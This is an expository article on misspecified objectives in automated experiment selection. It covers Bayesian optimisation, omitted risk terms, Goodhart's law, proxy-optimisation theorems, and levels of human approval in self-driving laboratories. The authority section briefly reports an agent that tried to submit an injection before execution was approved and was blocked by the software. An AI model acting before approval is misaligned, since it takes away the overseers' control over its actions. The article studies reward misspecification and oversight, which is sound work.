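# Misspecified objectives in automated experiment selection

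## How software chooses the next experiment

In automated experiment selection, software decides which experiment to run next. The software, called a selector, scores every experiment it could run and picks the one with the highest score. That score is the selector's objective. Statisticians worked out much of the theory in the 1950s, and machines that could act on it came decades later. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, begins the history of these machines with two robots: Adam, which chose and ran its own experiments on yeast genes, and Eve, which did the same for early drug discovery. Chemists and materials scientists now call a set-up a self-driving laboratory if software selects the experiments and robots carry them out in a closed loop. The newest selectors are research agents, which are AI systems that use a language model to propose, run and interpret experiments.

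An objective is misspecified when it ranks experiments differently from how the researchers would if they considered everything they care about. Often the objective omits a term for something that matters to them. The software can then work correctly and still pick an experiment that is useless, impossible or dangerous.

### The loop

Suppose a chemist wants the highest yield from a known reaction and lets software choose the solvent and the temperature. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The work goes round in a loop:

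1. The chemist lists the candidate experiments. Three solvents (ethanol, toluene and tetrahydrofuran) at four temperatures (40, 60, 80 and 100 °C) make twelve.
2. The laboratory runs a few of them, and the software fits a surrogate model to the results. This is a statistical model that predicts the outcomes of experiments not yet run. After four runs the best yield is 62%, from toluene at 80 °C.
3. The software turns each prediction into a score.
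4. It picks the candidate with the highest score, or a batch of high scorers if the equipment can run several at once.
5. A robot or a person carries out the experiment.
6. An instrument measures the product, and the laboratory records the yield along with the conditions.
7. The software adds the record to its data, refits the surrogate model and goes back to step 3, until the budget runs out or the chemist is satisfied.

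A campaign is a series of experiments in which each result informs the next choice. Campaigns differ in how they begin. *Dynamic language model representations for multi-objective reaction optimisation* (2026) spreads the first runs evenly over the whole search space, while *Bayesian optimization- and high-throughput-guided synthesis of monofluoroalkenes via defluorinative C–C bond formation* starts from conditions that chemists had found promising in related reactions.

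Most of the interest lies in step 3. The usual surrogate model is a Gaussian process, which returns two numbers for each untried condition: a predicted yield μ and a standard deviation σ. The standard deviation is small close to conditions the laboratory has tried and large far away from them. A common score built from the two is expected improvement, the average amount by which the new result would beat the best yield so far, y*, counting a result that fails to beat it as zero:

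$$EI = (\mu - y^*)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu - y^*}{\sigma}$$

Here Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal distribution. Say the model predicts a yield of 64 ± 3% for toluene at 100 °C, a condition close to one already tried, and 60 ± 12% for tetrahydrofuran at 100 °C, which is far from anything tried. The expected improvement is 2.45 points of yield for toluene and 3.85 for tetrahydrofuran. The selector picks tetrahydrofuran despite its lower predicted yield, because the wider uncertainty makes a large gain more likely.

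That is sensible behaviour for a search, but the formula has no term for pressure. Tetrahydrofuran boils at 66 °C, so it builds up pressure in a sealed vial at 100 °C.

### The general selection rule

Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, writes the choice made by a self-driving laboratory in a form with room for such matters:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a \in A}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}\,U(y,a) + \eta\, I(\omega; Y_a \mid D_t) - \lambda\,\mathrm{Cost}(a) - \kappa\,\mathrm{Risk}(a)\Big]$$

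In words, the chosen experiment maximises expected usefulness, plus weighted information gain, minus weighted cost, minus weighted risk. The symbols mean the following:

- *a* is a candidate experiment, *A* is the set of candidates, and *a_t* is the one the selector picks at round *t*.
- *y* is the outcome, *U(y, a)* is how useful that outcome would be, and 𝔼 averages over the outcomes that the model considers possible.
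- ω is the unknown truth about the system, *D_t* is the data so far, and *Y_a* is the still unknown result of experiment *a*. *I* is the expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty about ω that the result would bring.
- Cost(*a*) and Risk(*a*) are what they look like, in whatever units the laboratory uses.
- η, λ and κ are weights. They work as exchange rates: κ, for instance, fixes how much usefulness the laboratory would give up to avoid one unit of risk.

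Expected improvement is the special case in which usefulness is the gain over the best yield and all three weights are zero. For the two hot vials, suppose the risk is the percentage chance that the vial bursts and the yield measurement has an error of 3 points. The information gain of one measurement is then ½ log₂(1 + σ²/3²) bits.

| | Toluene, 100 °C | Tetrahydrofuran, 100 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Expected improvement (points of yield) | 2.45 | 3.85 |
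| Information gain (bits) | 0.50 | 2.04 |
| Cost (robot hours) | 1 | 1 |
| Risk (% chance of a burst vial) | 0.1 | 2 |
| Score with η = 1, λ = 0.5, κ = 2 | 2.25 | 1.39 |
| Score with κ = 0 | 2.45 | 5.39 |

With the risk term, the selector runs the toluene vial. Leaving the term out is the same as setting κ to zero, and tetrahydrofuran then scores highest by a wide margin.

Omitting a term from the objective does no harm while that term has the same value for every candidate. Both vials take an hour of robot time, so setting λ to zero would change both scores by the same amount and would not affect the choice. This also makes omissions hard to notice in advance. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) gives the example of a designer who tests a robot only on terrain without lava. The robot behaves the same way there whether its objective penalises lava or ignores it, but with the second objective it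 later drives into lava. Had the chemist's list stopped at 60 °C, below the boiling point of all three solvents, no number of successful runs would have revealed that κ was missing. Theorists have proved general results about incomplete objectives, which tend to do more harm as the search gets stronger.

Some requirements can be hard constraints instead of weighted terms. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter*, treat feasibility and safety limits as part of the decision problem, and one way to impose them is to remove from *A* any experiment that violates them. A hard constraint like this rules out an experiment whatever its score, whereas a penalty such as κ·Risk only subtracts from the score, so a large enough gain can outweigh it. Omitting a hard constraint leaves candidates in *A* that should have been removed.

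### Where selectors get their objectives

The running example uses Bayesian optimisation, which looks for the best outcome in few trials by using a surrogate model and its uncertainty. A person sets the objective by choosing which property to measure. EDBO, a tool of this type, came out of the chemist Abigail Doyle's group in 2021. *Synergizing chemical and AI communities for advancing laboratories of the future* (2025) describes how it used a Gaussian process with expected improvement to search over seven reaction parameters, including the solvent, its concentration and the temperature. People who care about two properties must either combine them into one objective or treat them as separate objectives. *Developing Sustainable Chemistry with AI* recounts a move from combining yield and cost into a single number to using algorithms that handle several objectives at once.

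Bayesian experimental design starts from a question about knowledge. The statistician Dennis Lindley gave it its decision-theoretic form in 1956. In that form, as *Optimal experimental design* (2024) sets out, the researcher picks a utility function to reflect the purpose of the experiment, and the design maximises its expected value. When the purpose is to learn about some unknown θ, the standard utility is information:

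$$EIG(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H[p(\theta)] - H[p(\theta \mid y, \xi)]\big]$$

The design of the experiment is ξ, and *H* is entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. The formula compares uncertainty about θ before and after the result, averaged over possible results. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, note that θ can be almost anything: a physical constant, the location of an optimum, or a future prediction. Whoever chooses θ therefore sets the objective, and the formula scores information about an uninteresting θ as highly as information about any other. Including costs is optional in this tradition. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* notes that a researcher can subtract them from the utility when they vary between designs.

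Active learning chooses the data that would most improve a predictive model. If the chemist wanted a reliable map of yields across all twelve conditions, a simple active learner would run the condition with the largest σ. The objective here comes from the model's uncertainty, so people choose the model and the candidates but don't write down a chemical goal.

The objective is harder to locate in research agents, since part of it is in a plain-language instruction and part is in whatever scoring the developers have added. Li reconstructs two examples as formulas. For systems in which several agents propose and rank hypotheses, such as Google's Co-Scientist, the score adds up novelty, plausibility, testability, feasibility and expected information gain, then subtracts the cost of testing. For The AI Scientist, a Sakana AI system that carries machine-learning projects through to a written paper,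 the score adds up benchmark results, novelty, paper quality and reviewers' scores, then subtracts cost. Both formulas are Li's schematic summaries, not the systems' code. Neither contains a term for risk, although Li's rule for self-driving laboratories does.

*Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) describes a hybrid in which a language model steers the first trials towards promising conditions and a Gaussian process refines them. On simulated reactions with six adjustable settings, including temperature and the share of water in the solvent, the hybrid matched or exceeded the final yield of a standard optimiser in far fewer trials. A language-model method without a calibrated surrogate started well but stalled below the best yield. The comparison used yield because that was the objective the simulated chemist requested.

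The methods differ, but each system's objective traces back to a person. King observes that current systems mostly work with objective functions and permissible actions that humans fixed in advance.

### Four ways a score goes wrong

Setting κ to zero is an omission. The other three faults can lead to the same burst vial or another bad choice, but they need different repairs.

Suppose the chemist includes the risk term but sets its weight, κ, to 1 when her real preference is 2. Tetrahydrofuran then scores 3.39 against 2.35 for toluene and ranks first again. The same happens for any κ below about 1.55.

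A poor proxy is a different problem. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what the researchers want. For example, the chemist might use conversion, the share of the starting material that has disappeared, in place of yield. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* when they screened six oxidant systems for making an organic dye. The two systems based on hypochlorite used up nearly all the starting material, but their best wells gave only about 7 to 8% of the product signal of the best permanganate well. A selector maximising conversion would therefore have picked poor conditions. The team tested each condition in only one well, but the more than tenfold difference is far larger than the estimated measurement uncertainty of about 13%.

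Finally, the objective can be right while the model behind it is wrong. Suppose κ is 2 and Risk correctly means the chance of a burst vial, but the software estimates that chance from records of open flasks. It estimates 0.1% for tetrahydrofuran, the score is 5.19, and the vial goes into the heater. More and better data will fix this error, but won't supply a term missing from the objective. Rainforth and colleagues concede that how well Bayesian design works depends on how well the model matches reality, and think that simpler heuristics can do better where nobody can build an accurate model.

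Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sort faulty objectives along similar lines. They trained software agents in four simulated settings on nine deliberately faulty objectives, then measured performance on the true objective. By their tally, true performance fell with one of the four objectives that had wrong weights and with three of the four that changed what was counted. It also fell with the ninth, which measured traffic speed on only part of the road. These nine simulations cannot establish which fault is worse in a laboratory. In one of the harmful cases, a simulated policymaker balanced public health against the economy but ignored political cost. Pan and colleagues class this with the poor proxies, but omission seems the better label, because restoring the political term fully corrects the objective.

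In experiment selection the omitted terms fall into four kinds:

- Scientific value is what a result would teach: a selector that scores only yield may spend twenty runs going from 93% to 94% while the chemists want to know why the reaction fails on a related molecule.
- Feasibility is whether the laboratory can do the experiment at all: the highest-scoring solvent may be one in which the starting material does not dissolve.
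- Safety is the harm an experiment could do: the tetrahydrofuran vial is a case.
- Strategic considerations are the effects on the rest of the research programme: a run may use up the last gram of a material that next month's experiment needs.

People leave these out for ordinary reasons. Some take a lot of computing. Canty, Bennett and colleagues report in *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs* that researchers screening candidate materials by computer often check last whether anyone could make them, for this reason. Others are hard to quantify. Before a selector can use "optimise for sustainability", someone has to turn it into toxicity scores, waste and carbon footprint, and each of those is a proxy with its own problems. Fields also differ in what they usually consider. According to *Highly parallel optimisation of chemical reactions through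 automation and machine intelligence*, industrial process chemists have to weigh economic, environmental, health and safety demands that academic chemists often leave out when they optimise yield and selectivity.

### Authority

How much harm a bad objective does depends on the selector's authority, which is the set of experiments it may start without a person's approval. Authority is separate from ability, and King remarks that operators may closely supervise a highly capable system for safety or legal reasons.

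At the lowest level of autonomy, the software only gives advice, and a person decides and runs the experiment. At the second level, the software prepares the whole experiment and a person approves each run. At the third, called bounded operation, a person approves limits once and the selector works freely within them. At the fourth, people only monitor the system and handle exceptions, and at the highest level it runs unattended. *Safe-SDL* (2026) describes similar levels and recommends that each move up depend on demonstrated competence, which leaves open what counts as a demonstration. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) describes full autonomy as an unacceptable operational risk at national facilities shared by many groups, where failures are costly and every user's experiment is different.

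The dye screen of Liu and colleagues is an example of bounded operation. Chemists reviewed the reaction plan, and the agent was authorized only to measure wells on the finished plate. An expert approved the objective, method, injection volume, number of injections and permitted wells, then switched on execution in a separate step, and could stop the agent at any time. When the agent tried to submit an injection before execution was switched on, the software blocked it. The agent later submitted 13 wells over almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher.

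About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went into the campaign record without going through the approval step.

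## Why a missing term matters more as the search gets stronger

The chemist's software chose from twelve conditions and, without a risk term, picked the vial that might burst. A longer list would have included more conditions with very high scores, and the heat that raises the yield also raises the pressure. The top-scoring condition from a long list can therefore be more dangerous than the one from a short list, even though the objective is equally incomplete in both cases. A stronger search can also do harm by using up something the score omits, such as safety margin or scarce material, for a small gain in what the score measures.

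### Taking from what the score leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model this second kind of harm. They describe the state of the world by *L* attributes, each of them something a person values, and make these assumptions:

- The true value *U*(*s*) of a state *s* is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- Resources are limited. A state is possible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, and *C* also rises with every attribute, so more of anything uses up some of the budget.
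- Each attribute has a lower bound, below which it cannot fall.
- The proxy mentions only *J* of the attributes, with *J* < *L*, and rises with each of those.

An optimiser starts from an initial state and changes it step by step, within the budget, until the proxy is as high as it can go. The model has no uncertainty or measurement error, so any harm comes from the omission alone.

By Theorem 1, if this process converges, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lower bound, however much people care about it. Suppose the process settled on a state with some unmentioned attribute above its minimum. Lowering that attribute slightly would free part of the budget without changing the score. Spending the freed budget on a mentioned attribute would then raise the score, so the state was not the maximum.

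That need not be bad. If the attribute is the stock of a cheap solvent, using it all up may be exactly right. Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. The first is that for every level *u*, the states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u* form a compact set. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction makes the state either impossible or worth less than *u*. Diminishing returns tend to produce this. The second is that some unmentioned attribute has a low enough lower bound. When both hold, fully optimising any proxy that leaves out an attribute results in a true value of *u* or less, however low *u* is set.

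*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) examines when maximising a proxy does harm, and one of its examples shows how the harm can depend on how low an attribute is allowed to fall. There are two attributes, *x* and *y*. True value is *x* + *y*, the budget is 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, and the proxy is *x* alone. Starting from (3, 3), which has a true value of 6, the optimiser lowers *y* to raise *x*. If *y* cannot fall below 0, the process stops near (4.25, 0), a modest loss. If the bound is −10 instead, it stops near (4.32, −10), where the true value is about −5.7. Lowering the bound further can make the final true value arbitrarily low while adding almost nothing to *x*.

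### Four attributes and one budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a website that recommends content. The website has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Its true value is the sum of the four. No attribute can fall below 0, and their squares can total at most 100. The same arithmetic can describe an imaginary laboratory whose score includes yield and speed but omits safety margin and the stock of a scarce material.

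The laboratory starts at (2, 2, 6.78, 6.78), which uses the whole budget. The optimiser then raises yield and speed together by lowering the other two.

| Yield and speed (each) | Safety margin and stock (each) | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.78 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| 4 | 5.83 | 8.0 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| 6.78 | 2 | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

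Until the shares are equal, the incomplete score is a good guide, because yield and speed start low and are easy to raise, and the laboratory has safety margin to spare. After that, raising the score lowers true value, slowly at first. The last half-point of score lowers it by 3.4 points. Anyone watching the score would see steady progress even as true value fell, and an early audit of all four attributes would have found their total improving.

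The bound at 0 keeps this from becoming a disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's version does not strictly meet the conditions of Theorem 2, although they say it does. The theorem requires a constraint that rises with every attribute over its whole range, but a square increases as its attribute falls below zero, so the optimiser would gain nothing by pushing the safety margin to −5. Theorem 1 is enough to explain where the table ends.

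### Three ways out

One way to avoid this problem is to hold the unmentioned attributes fixed. Any gain in the score is then a gain in true value, because nothing else has changed. In the example, this allows no gain, because safety margin and stock take up 92 of the 100 units of budget and yield and speed already use the other 8. The method helps only a laboratory with unused budget. It also requires people to hold fixed attributes they may not have thought of, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede is difficult when the set is large and unknown.

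Another is to update the proxy as the state changes. They define the sensitivity of an attribute as the true value gained per unit of budget spent on it:

$$\text{sensitivity}_i = \frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

In the example, the sensitivity to each attribute is 1/(2*s_i*). At the start it is 0.25 for yield and speed and 0.07 for the other two, so yield and speed are the right attributes to include in the proxy. At equal shares, all four sensitivities are 0.10 and no trade is worth making. By Theorem 3, a proxy built from the most sensitive attributes is reliable within some neighbourhood of the current state, provided the optimiser is efficient, meaning it lowers an omitted attribute only as far as a gain in the score requires. An inefficient optimiser could destroy the safety margin for a negligible gain in yield, so the best guaranteed result is zero gain,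 achieved by switching it off at once.

People have to review the state before the optimiser leaves the reliable neighbourhood, so it must not move far between reviews. Suppose yield and speed each rise by 0.5 per round. With a review every three rounds, people see both at 3.5 and then at 5, where true value peaks, and stop the search there. If the first review comes after ten rounds, both have reached 7 and true value has dropped to 16, below where it started. A laboratory that doubles the speed of its robots has to halve the interval between reviews to keep the same guarantee.

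Combining the methods can reach the best possible state, under extra assumptions about the shapes of *U* and *C*. In each round, the proxy includes only the most and least sensitive attributes, and all the others stay fixed. People then choose a new pair. Two rounds are enough in the example. Yield and safety margin both reach 5 in the first, and speed and stock both reach 5 in the second.

Neth finds this too convenient, because choosing the pair requires measuring every attribute and its effect on true value, and people who had those measurements would hardly need a proxy. He prefers "chill optimization", which means stopping when things get worse and then looking for a better proxy. This requires only a sense of whether true value is rising or falling, but even that can be hard to get when effects are delayed or something unrelated is also going wrong.

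### The winner of a longer list

The damage does not depend on a shared budget. Suppose each candidate experiment has a score *S* and a hazard *H*, the selector sees only *S*, and any hazard above 2 is unacceptable. Across candidates both are standard normal, with a correlation of 0.6 because conditions such as high temperature raise both. Among candidates with score *s*, hazard is then normal with mean 0.6*s* and standard deviation √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8, so

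$$P(H > 2 \mid S = s) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.6\,s - 2}{0.8}\right)$$

The best of 100 candidates scores about 2.5 on average, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. Averaging the formula over the possible top scores gives the chance that the winner is unacceptable:

| Candidates scored | Correlation 0.6 | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a random pick) | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 11% | 4% | 2.3% |
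| 100 | 28% | 6% | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 47% | 8% | 2.3% |
| 10,000 | 65% | 11% | 2.3% |

Every row uses the same objective and the same population of candidates. Only the number of candidates the software scores increases, and it can be far larger than the number the laboratory ever runs. Even the weak correlation multiplies the risk almost fivefold by the last row. It would be easy to overlook, because a standard significance test on 100 past experiments would miss a correlation of 0.2 about half the time.

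The last column shows when a search can leave out hazard without adding to the danger. If hazard is independent of the score, a stronger search is no more likely to pick a dangerous candidate than a random draw. If the correlation is negative, searching harder makes the winner safer. The omission also adds no danger when every candidate has the same hazard, just as leaving out robot time didn't matter for the chemist's two vials, which took equal time. Even when the search adds no danger, at 2.3% a run, a campaign of 100 runs has a 90% chance of including at least one unacceptable experiment.

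A correlation of zero guarantees independence only under special assumptions, such as the joint normal distribution used here. Pressure may have no effect on yield in a laboratory's records up to 60 °C but a large effect at 100 °C. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related point that a proxy's correlation with the target in a reference distribution doesn't establish that maximising the proxy will maximise the target, though it adds that not every proxy turns harmful under optimisation.

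### Goodhart's law

This is usually called Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The idea comes from a 1975 remark on monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. Keith Hoskin reformulated it, and Marilyn Strathern made it popular in the 1990s. The law is too sweeping, since a measure can get somewhat worse when it becomes a target and still be worth pursuing.

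In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) write the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy, and distinguish four cases by what happens to the goal among items whose measure exceeds a rising threshold. In the best case, the measure stays informative and the goal rises to its maximum. In the benign case, the goal still rises to its maximum, though its correlation with the measure disappears among the top scorers. In the weak case, the goal levels off below its maximum, and in the strong case it falls to its minimum.

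When the goal and the discrepancy are jointly normal and the goal varies more, the outcome is provably benign. The hazard example shows that normal distributions can also produce other outcomes. Let a candidate's true value be *S* − κ*H*, where κ is again the value lost per unit of hazard. The expected true value at score *s* is then (1 − 0.6κ)*s*. With κ = 1, the highest-scoring of 100 candidates is worth 1.0 on average and the highest-scoring of 10,000 is worth 1.5, so more search helps. More search makes the result worse once κ exceeds 1.67; at κ = 2, the averages are −0.5 and −0.8.

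When κ = 1, the average outcome improves as the list grows, but the share of winners over the hazard limit rises to 65%. A laboratory that judged its selector by the average outcome would be pleased with it, even though the average is the wrong measure if the limit must not be exceeded.

Over-optimising does more harm when the discrepancy has a heavy tail, meaning that it takes extreme values relatively often. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of over-optimising depends critically on this tail. If huge discrepancies are more common than huge successes, a record score is more likely to come from a discrepancy. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, large discrepancies also tend to accompany small values of the goal, and raising the threshold drives the expected value of the goal to zero.

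Keeping the search weak often helps, but it fails if the error lies close to where the search begins. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a system with five possible outputs. When the score overrated two rare, poor outputs, optimisation raised the true reward to a peak of 0.67, then lowered it to 0.40. When the score most overrated an output that was already common, the true reward fell from the start. Even a method designed to restrict the optimisation ended with a score of 0.87 and a true reward of 0.04.

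### Proxies that mention everything

A laboratory might respond by adding a term for every attribute it can think of, with rough weights. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems don't cover that case. Neth lists this as a limitation of their model, since a proxy may include every attribute and still be too simple, for instance by adding two attributes without weighting them. He still thinks proxies that omit attributes are worth studying, and his main criticism is of Theorem 2.

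He objects that the compactness condition is too weak, because a lower bound can prevent the loss. If his two-attribute example starts at (2, 2), worth 4, maximising *x* alone ends at 4.25, a small improvement. He also objects that the condition is too strong, because it excludes any true value that has a worst possible level, and a proxy can do harm even when such a level exists. This second objection matters for laboratories, where most accidents have a worst case.

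Neth replaces compactness with a condition called Actual Balance. Some unmentioned attribute must be above its minimum today, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum must be worse than today's. Theorem 1 then implies that full optimisation leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The four-attribute laboratory narrowly meets this condition, since the best it could do with no safety margin is 17.3, compared with 17.6 at the start.

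In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study the proxies that Neth's remark left open. These "tradeoff proxies" rise with every attribute people care about and err only in how they trade one against another. The paper assumes that the set of possible states is bounded, that true value and proxy are continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute, and that optimising power grows without limit. It proves that some tradeoff proxy drives true value down to a level η or below exactly when the Pareto frontier, where no attribute can rise unless another falls, contains a state worth η or less. In the paper's restaurant example, one proxy rises with both meals served and customer satisfaction but reaches its maximum where satisfaction has been sacrificed completely.

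In the four-attribute laboratory, the worst points on the frontier put the whole budget into a single attribute, as in (10, 0, 0, 0), which is worth 10. So there is a proxy that mentions all four attributes and still ends below the 14.1 that came from omitting two. It has to be a strange one. Suppose instead that the proxy is a weighted sum with the correct weight of 1 on yield and speed and too little on safety margin and stock. Full optimisation then leads to these end states:

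| Weight on safety margin and stock | True value at the end |
|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 20.0 |
| 0.5 | 19.0 |
| 0.3 | 17.6 |
| 0.1 | 15.5 |
| 0 (omitted) | 14.1 |

Halving the weights on the neglected pair loses 5% of the achievable value. The laboratory does better than its starting point as long as the pair gets at least about 30% of its proper weight. A crude term is therefore much better than none here. This is compatible with the theorem, which only concerns how bad the worst tradeoff proxy can be. Errors in the weights do little harm here partly because the budget has a rounded shape. If the attributes traded off along a straight line, a small error in the weights could send the optimiser to a corner.

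Cross and colleagues also prove two bleaker results about proxies that agree with true value almost everywhere. In a finite world where people rate no state as perfect, one wrong rating is enough for catastrophe. Their example is a railway junction with four switch settings. The proxy matches human values on three and gives the top rating to the fourth, in which two trains collide. In a continuous world, a proxy can be close to true value with any probability short of certainty and still lead to the worst possible state, because it has a thin spike there.

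Suppose one candidate experiment in 10,000 is dangerous and the score wrongly ranks it first. A selector that maximises the score would run it next, whereas someone picking at random would almost never run it.

### From worst cases to laboratories

These results prove that a bad proxy exists, but not how often a laboratory would end up with one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this. To estimate the odds, they would need a probability distribution over the proxies that a design process produces, which their model lacks. They also describe the spiked proxy as not particularly natural. They still take the results as a reason to limit optimisation, for example with quantilisers, which choose at random from the top-scoring fraction of options. The title of *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a paper on imperfect rewards in machine learning, suggests that some errors may even be useful.

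The theorems also describe where an unlimited search ends up. Neth stresses that they don't establish how quickly the harm arrives, so a campaign of forty runs might stop while the proxy is still helping. Similarly, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, in its model, a sufficiently capable optimiser causes catastrophe unless people specify its objective in astronomical detail. But if its capability is sufficiently constrained, some proxy does better than the status quo, no matter how little detail people supply. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' Law".

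How far a laboratory is from the limit depends on its candidates. A selector with twelve conditions on its list finds the exact maximum of its score in one pass, so its search is already as strong as it can be. The laboratory is protected because someone chose those twelve, and it loses that protection when software invents the candidates. The trade-offs may also be milder than in the model. A better catalyst can raise the yield at a lower temperature and improve the safety margin, and a laboratory with many such improvements left is well inside its budget.

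To tell how much the missing term matters, a laboratory needs to know how the omitted attribute varies with the score near the top of its list, and none of the theorems gives this. If people can assess hazard without running the experiment, they can check by comparing top-scoring candidates with random picks. In the example with correlation 0.6, twenty winners, each from a separate list of 100, would include five or six unacceptable candidates on average, compared with about 0.5 among twenty random picks.

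## When information gain stands in for scientific value

When scientists want to understand a system rather than maximise a yield, the experiment selector usually maximises expected information gain about some unknown θ. Information gain is closer than yield to what they want, but it is still a proxy for scientific value.

Rainforth and colleagues give a second form of the formula, which is easier to reason with:

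$$EIG(\xi) = H[p(y \mid \xi)] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[p(y \mid \theta, \xi)]\big]$$

The first term measures how unpredictable the result *y* of design ξ is given what we know now. The second measures how unpredictable *y* would remain if we already knew θ. The difference is the unpredictability that comes from not knowing θ, which is how much we expect to learn about θ from the experiment.

### The case for information gain

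José Bernardo justified Lindley's measure in 1979, and *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) restates his justification in terms of forecasts. A scientist publishes a probability for every possible value of θ, and her score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the true one. She can't expect to gain by reporting anything other than what she believes. The average improvement in her score from running an experiment equals the experiment's expected information gain. If θ is the better of two catalysts, a forecast of 50% for each scores log₂ 0.5 = −1 and a correct forecast of 100% scores 0, so an experiment that settles the question improves her score by 1 bit.

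Rainforth and colleagues also note that the information gains from each step of a campaign add up to the total gain, provided the software updates all the model's parameters as it goes. Rewriting the model in different units or parameters doesn't change the gain, though it can affect several older criteria. Researchers also don't have to specify what the knowledge is for, which is an advantage in basic research but also the source of the measure's problems.

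### Two bits or one

Suppose the chemist must choose between two catalysts, each equally likely to be the better one. Her software's model also contains a nuisance parameter, a quantity the model needs but nobody wants to learn about. This parameter is a baseline offset in the detector, which has four equally likely values and shifts the readings of both catalysts by the same amount. Experiment A reveals the offset, while experiment B reveals which catalyst is better, since the offset cancels out of the comparison.

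| | Experiment A | Experiment B |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain about everything in the model | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Chance of choosing the better catalyst afterwards | 0.5 | 1 |
| Decision value | 0 | 0.5 |

A selector that maximises information gain runs A, and the chemist is left tossing a coin. The last row comes from a different objective:

$$V(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\max_{d}\, \mathbb{E}[u(d,\theta) \mid y, \xi]\Big] - \max_{d}\, \mathbb{E}[u(d,\theta)]$$

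Here *d* is the decision and *u* is how well it turns out, which is 1 for the better catalyst and 0 for the other. The formula compares the best choice after the result with the best choice now. If no possible result would change the choice, the experiment is worth nothing.

This example is easy to repair. The chemist can keep the offset in the model but define θ as the identity of the better catalyst, so that A gives 0 bits and B gives 1. Rainforth and colleagues describe this treatment of nuisance parameters as a normal part of the method. But it doesn't help when everything in θ matters and some of it matters much more. Suppose the better catalyst adds 10 points of yield, and another experiment would reveal which of two stirrers adds 0.2 points. Each experiment gives 1 bit. Choosing without the result loses half the difference on average, so the catalyst experiment is worth 5 points of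 yield and the stirrer experiment is worth 0.1.

Selecting by decision value can also undervalue useful experiments. If the chemist could test the catalysts only on two separate detectors, she might have to measure the offset between the detectors before she could compare the results. That measurement would change no decision by itself, so a selector that scores one experiment at a time would give it a value of zero. Its information gain would still be positive because the offset is unknown. This seems the best argument for using information gain as a default, since it still works when nobody can list the decisions that the knowledge will serve.

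### A cheaper measure that can leave the parameters unknown

Information gain takes a lot of computation, so researchers have turned to substitutes such as Fisher information gain, which dates from 2016. Fisher information measures how strongly the expected results respond to a small change in each parameter, relative to the noise, and many common models have an exact formula for it. The selector adds up these sensitivities over all runs and parameters, then averages the total over the prior.

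Overstall (2020), in *Properties of Fisher information gain for Bayesian design of experiments*, proves that designs which maximise this sum can make the parameters impossible to identify. His simplest case has one setting *x* between −1 and 1 and a model with two unknowns:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x^2 + \text{noise}$$

With a noise variance of 1, a run at *x* contributes 1 + *x*⁴ to the score. This is largest at *x* = −1 and *x* = 1, so the highest-scoring design puts every run at one of these ends. But *x*² equals 1 at both ends, so every run measures only the sum β₀ + β₁. If the sum is 10, no number of these runs can show whether β₀ and β₁ are 9 and 1 or 2 and 8. Estimating the curvature requires some runs between the ends.

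| | Ten runs at the ends | Five at the ends, five at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher information gain | 20 | 15 |
| Expected information gain | 2.2 bits | 2.7 bits |
| Can the data separate β₀ from β₁? | No | Yes |

The middle row assumes that both unknowns have independent normal priors with a standard deviation of 1. Proper information gain ranks the two designs correctly, so the error comes from the substitute. The substitute adds up the sensitivity to each parameter separately and doesn't account for whether two parameters have the same effect on the data.

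More realistic models have the same problem. For a drug whose concentration rises and then falls over a day, Overstall finds that the best design takes every sample at 24 hours, the last moment allowed, so the rates of uptake and elimination can't be estimated separately. In a logistic model with five unknowns, the best design uses at most two distinct settings. He adds that none of this matters if Fisher information gain represents the experiment's aim and the later analysis is Bayesian, because the prior then supplies the information the data lack. Few laboratories, if any, seem likely to have that aim. More broadly, he argues that people often choose a default utility because it is practical.

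### Why a reward for surprise leads to noise

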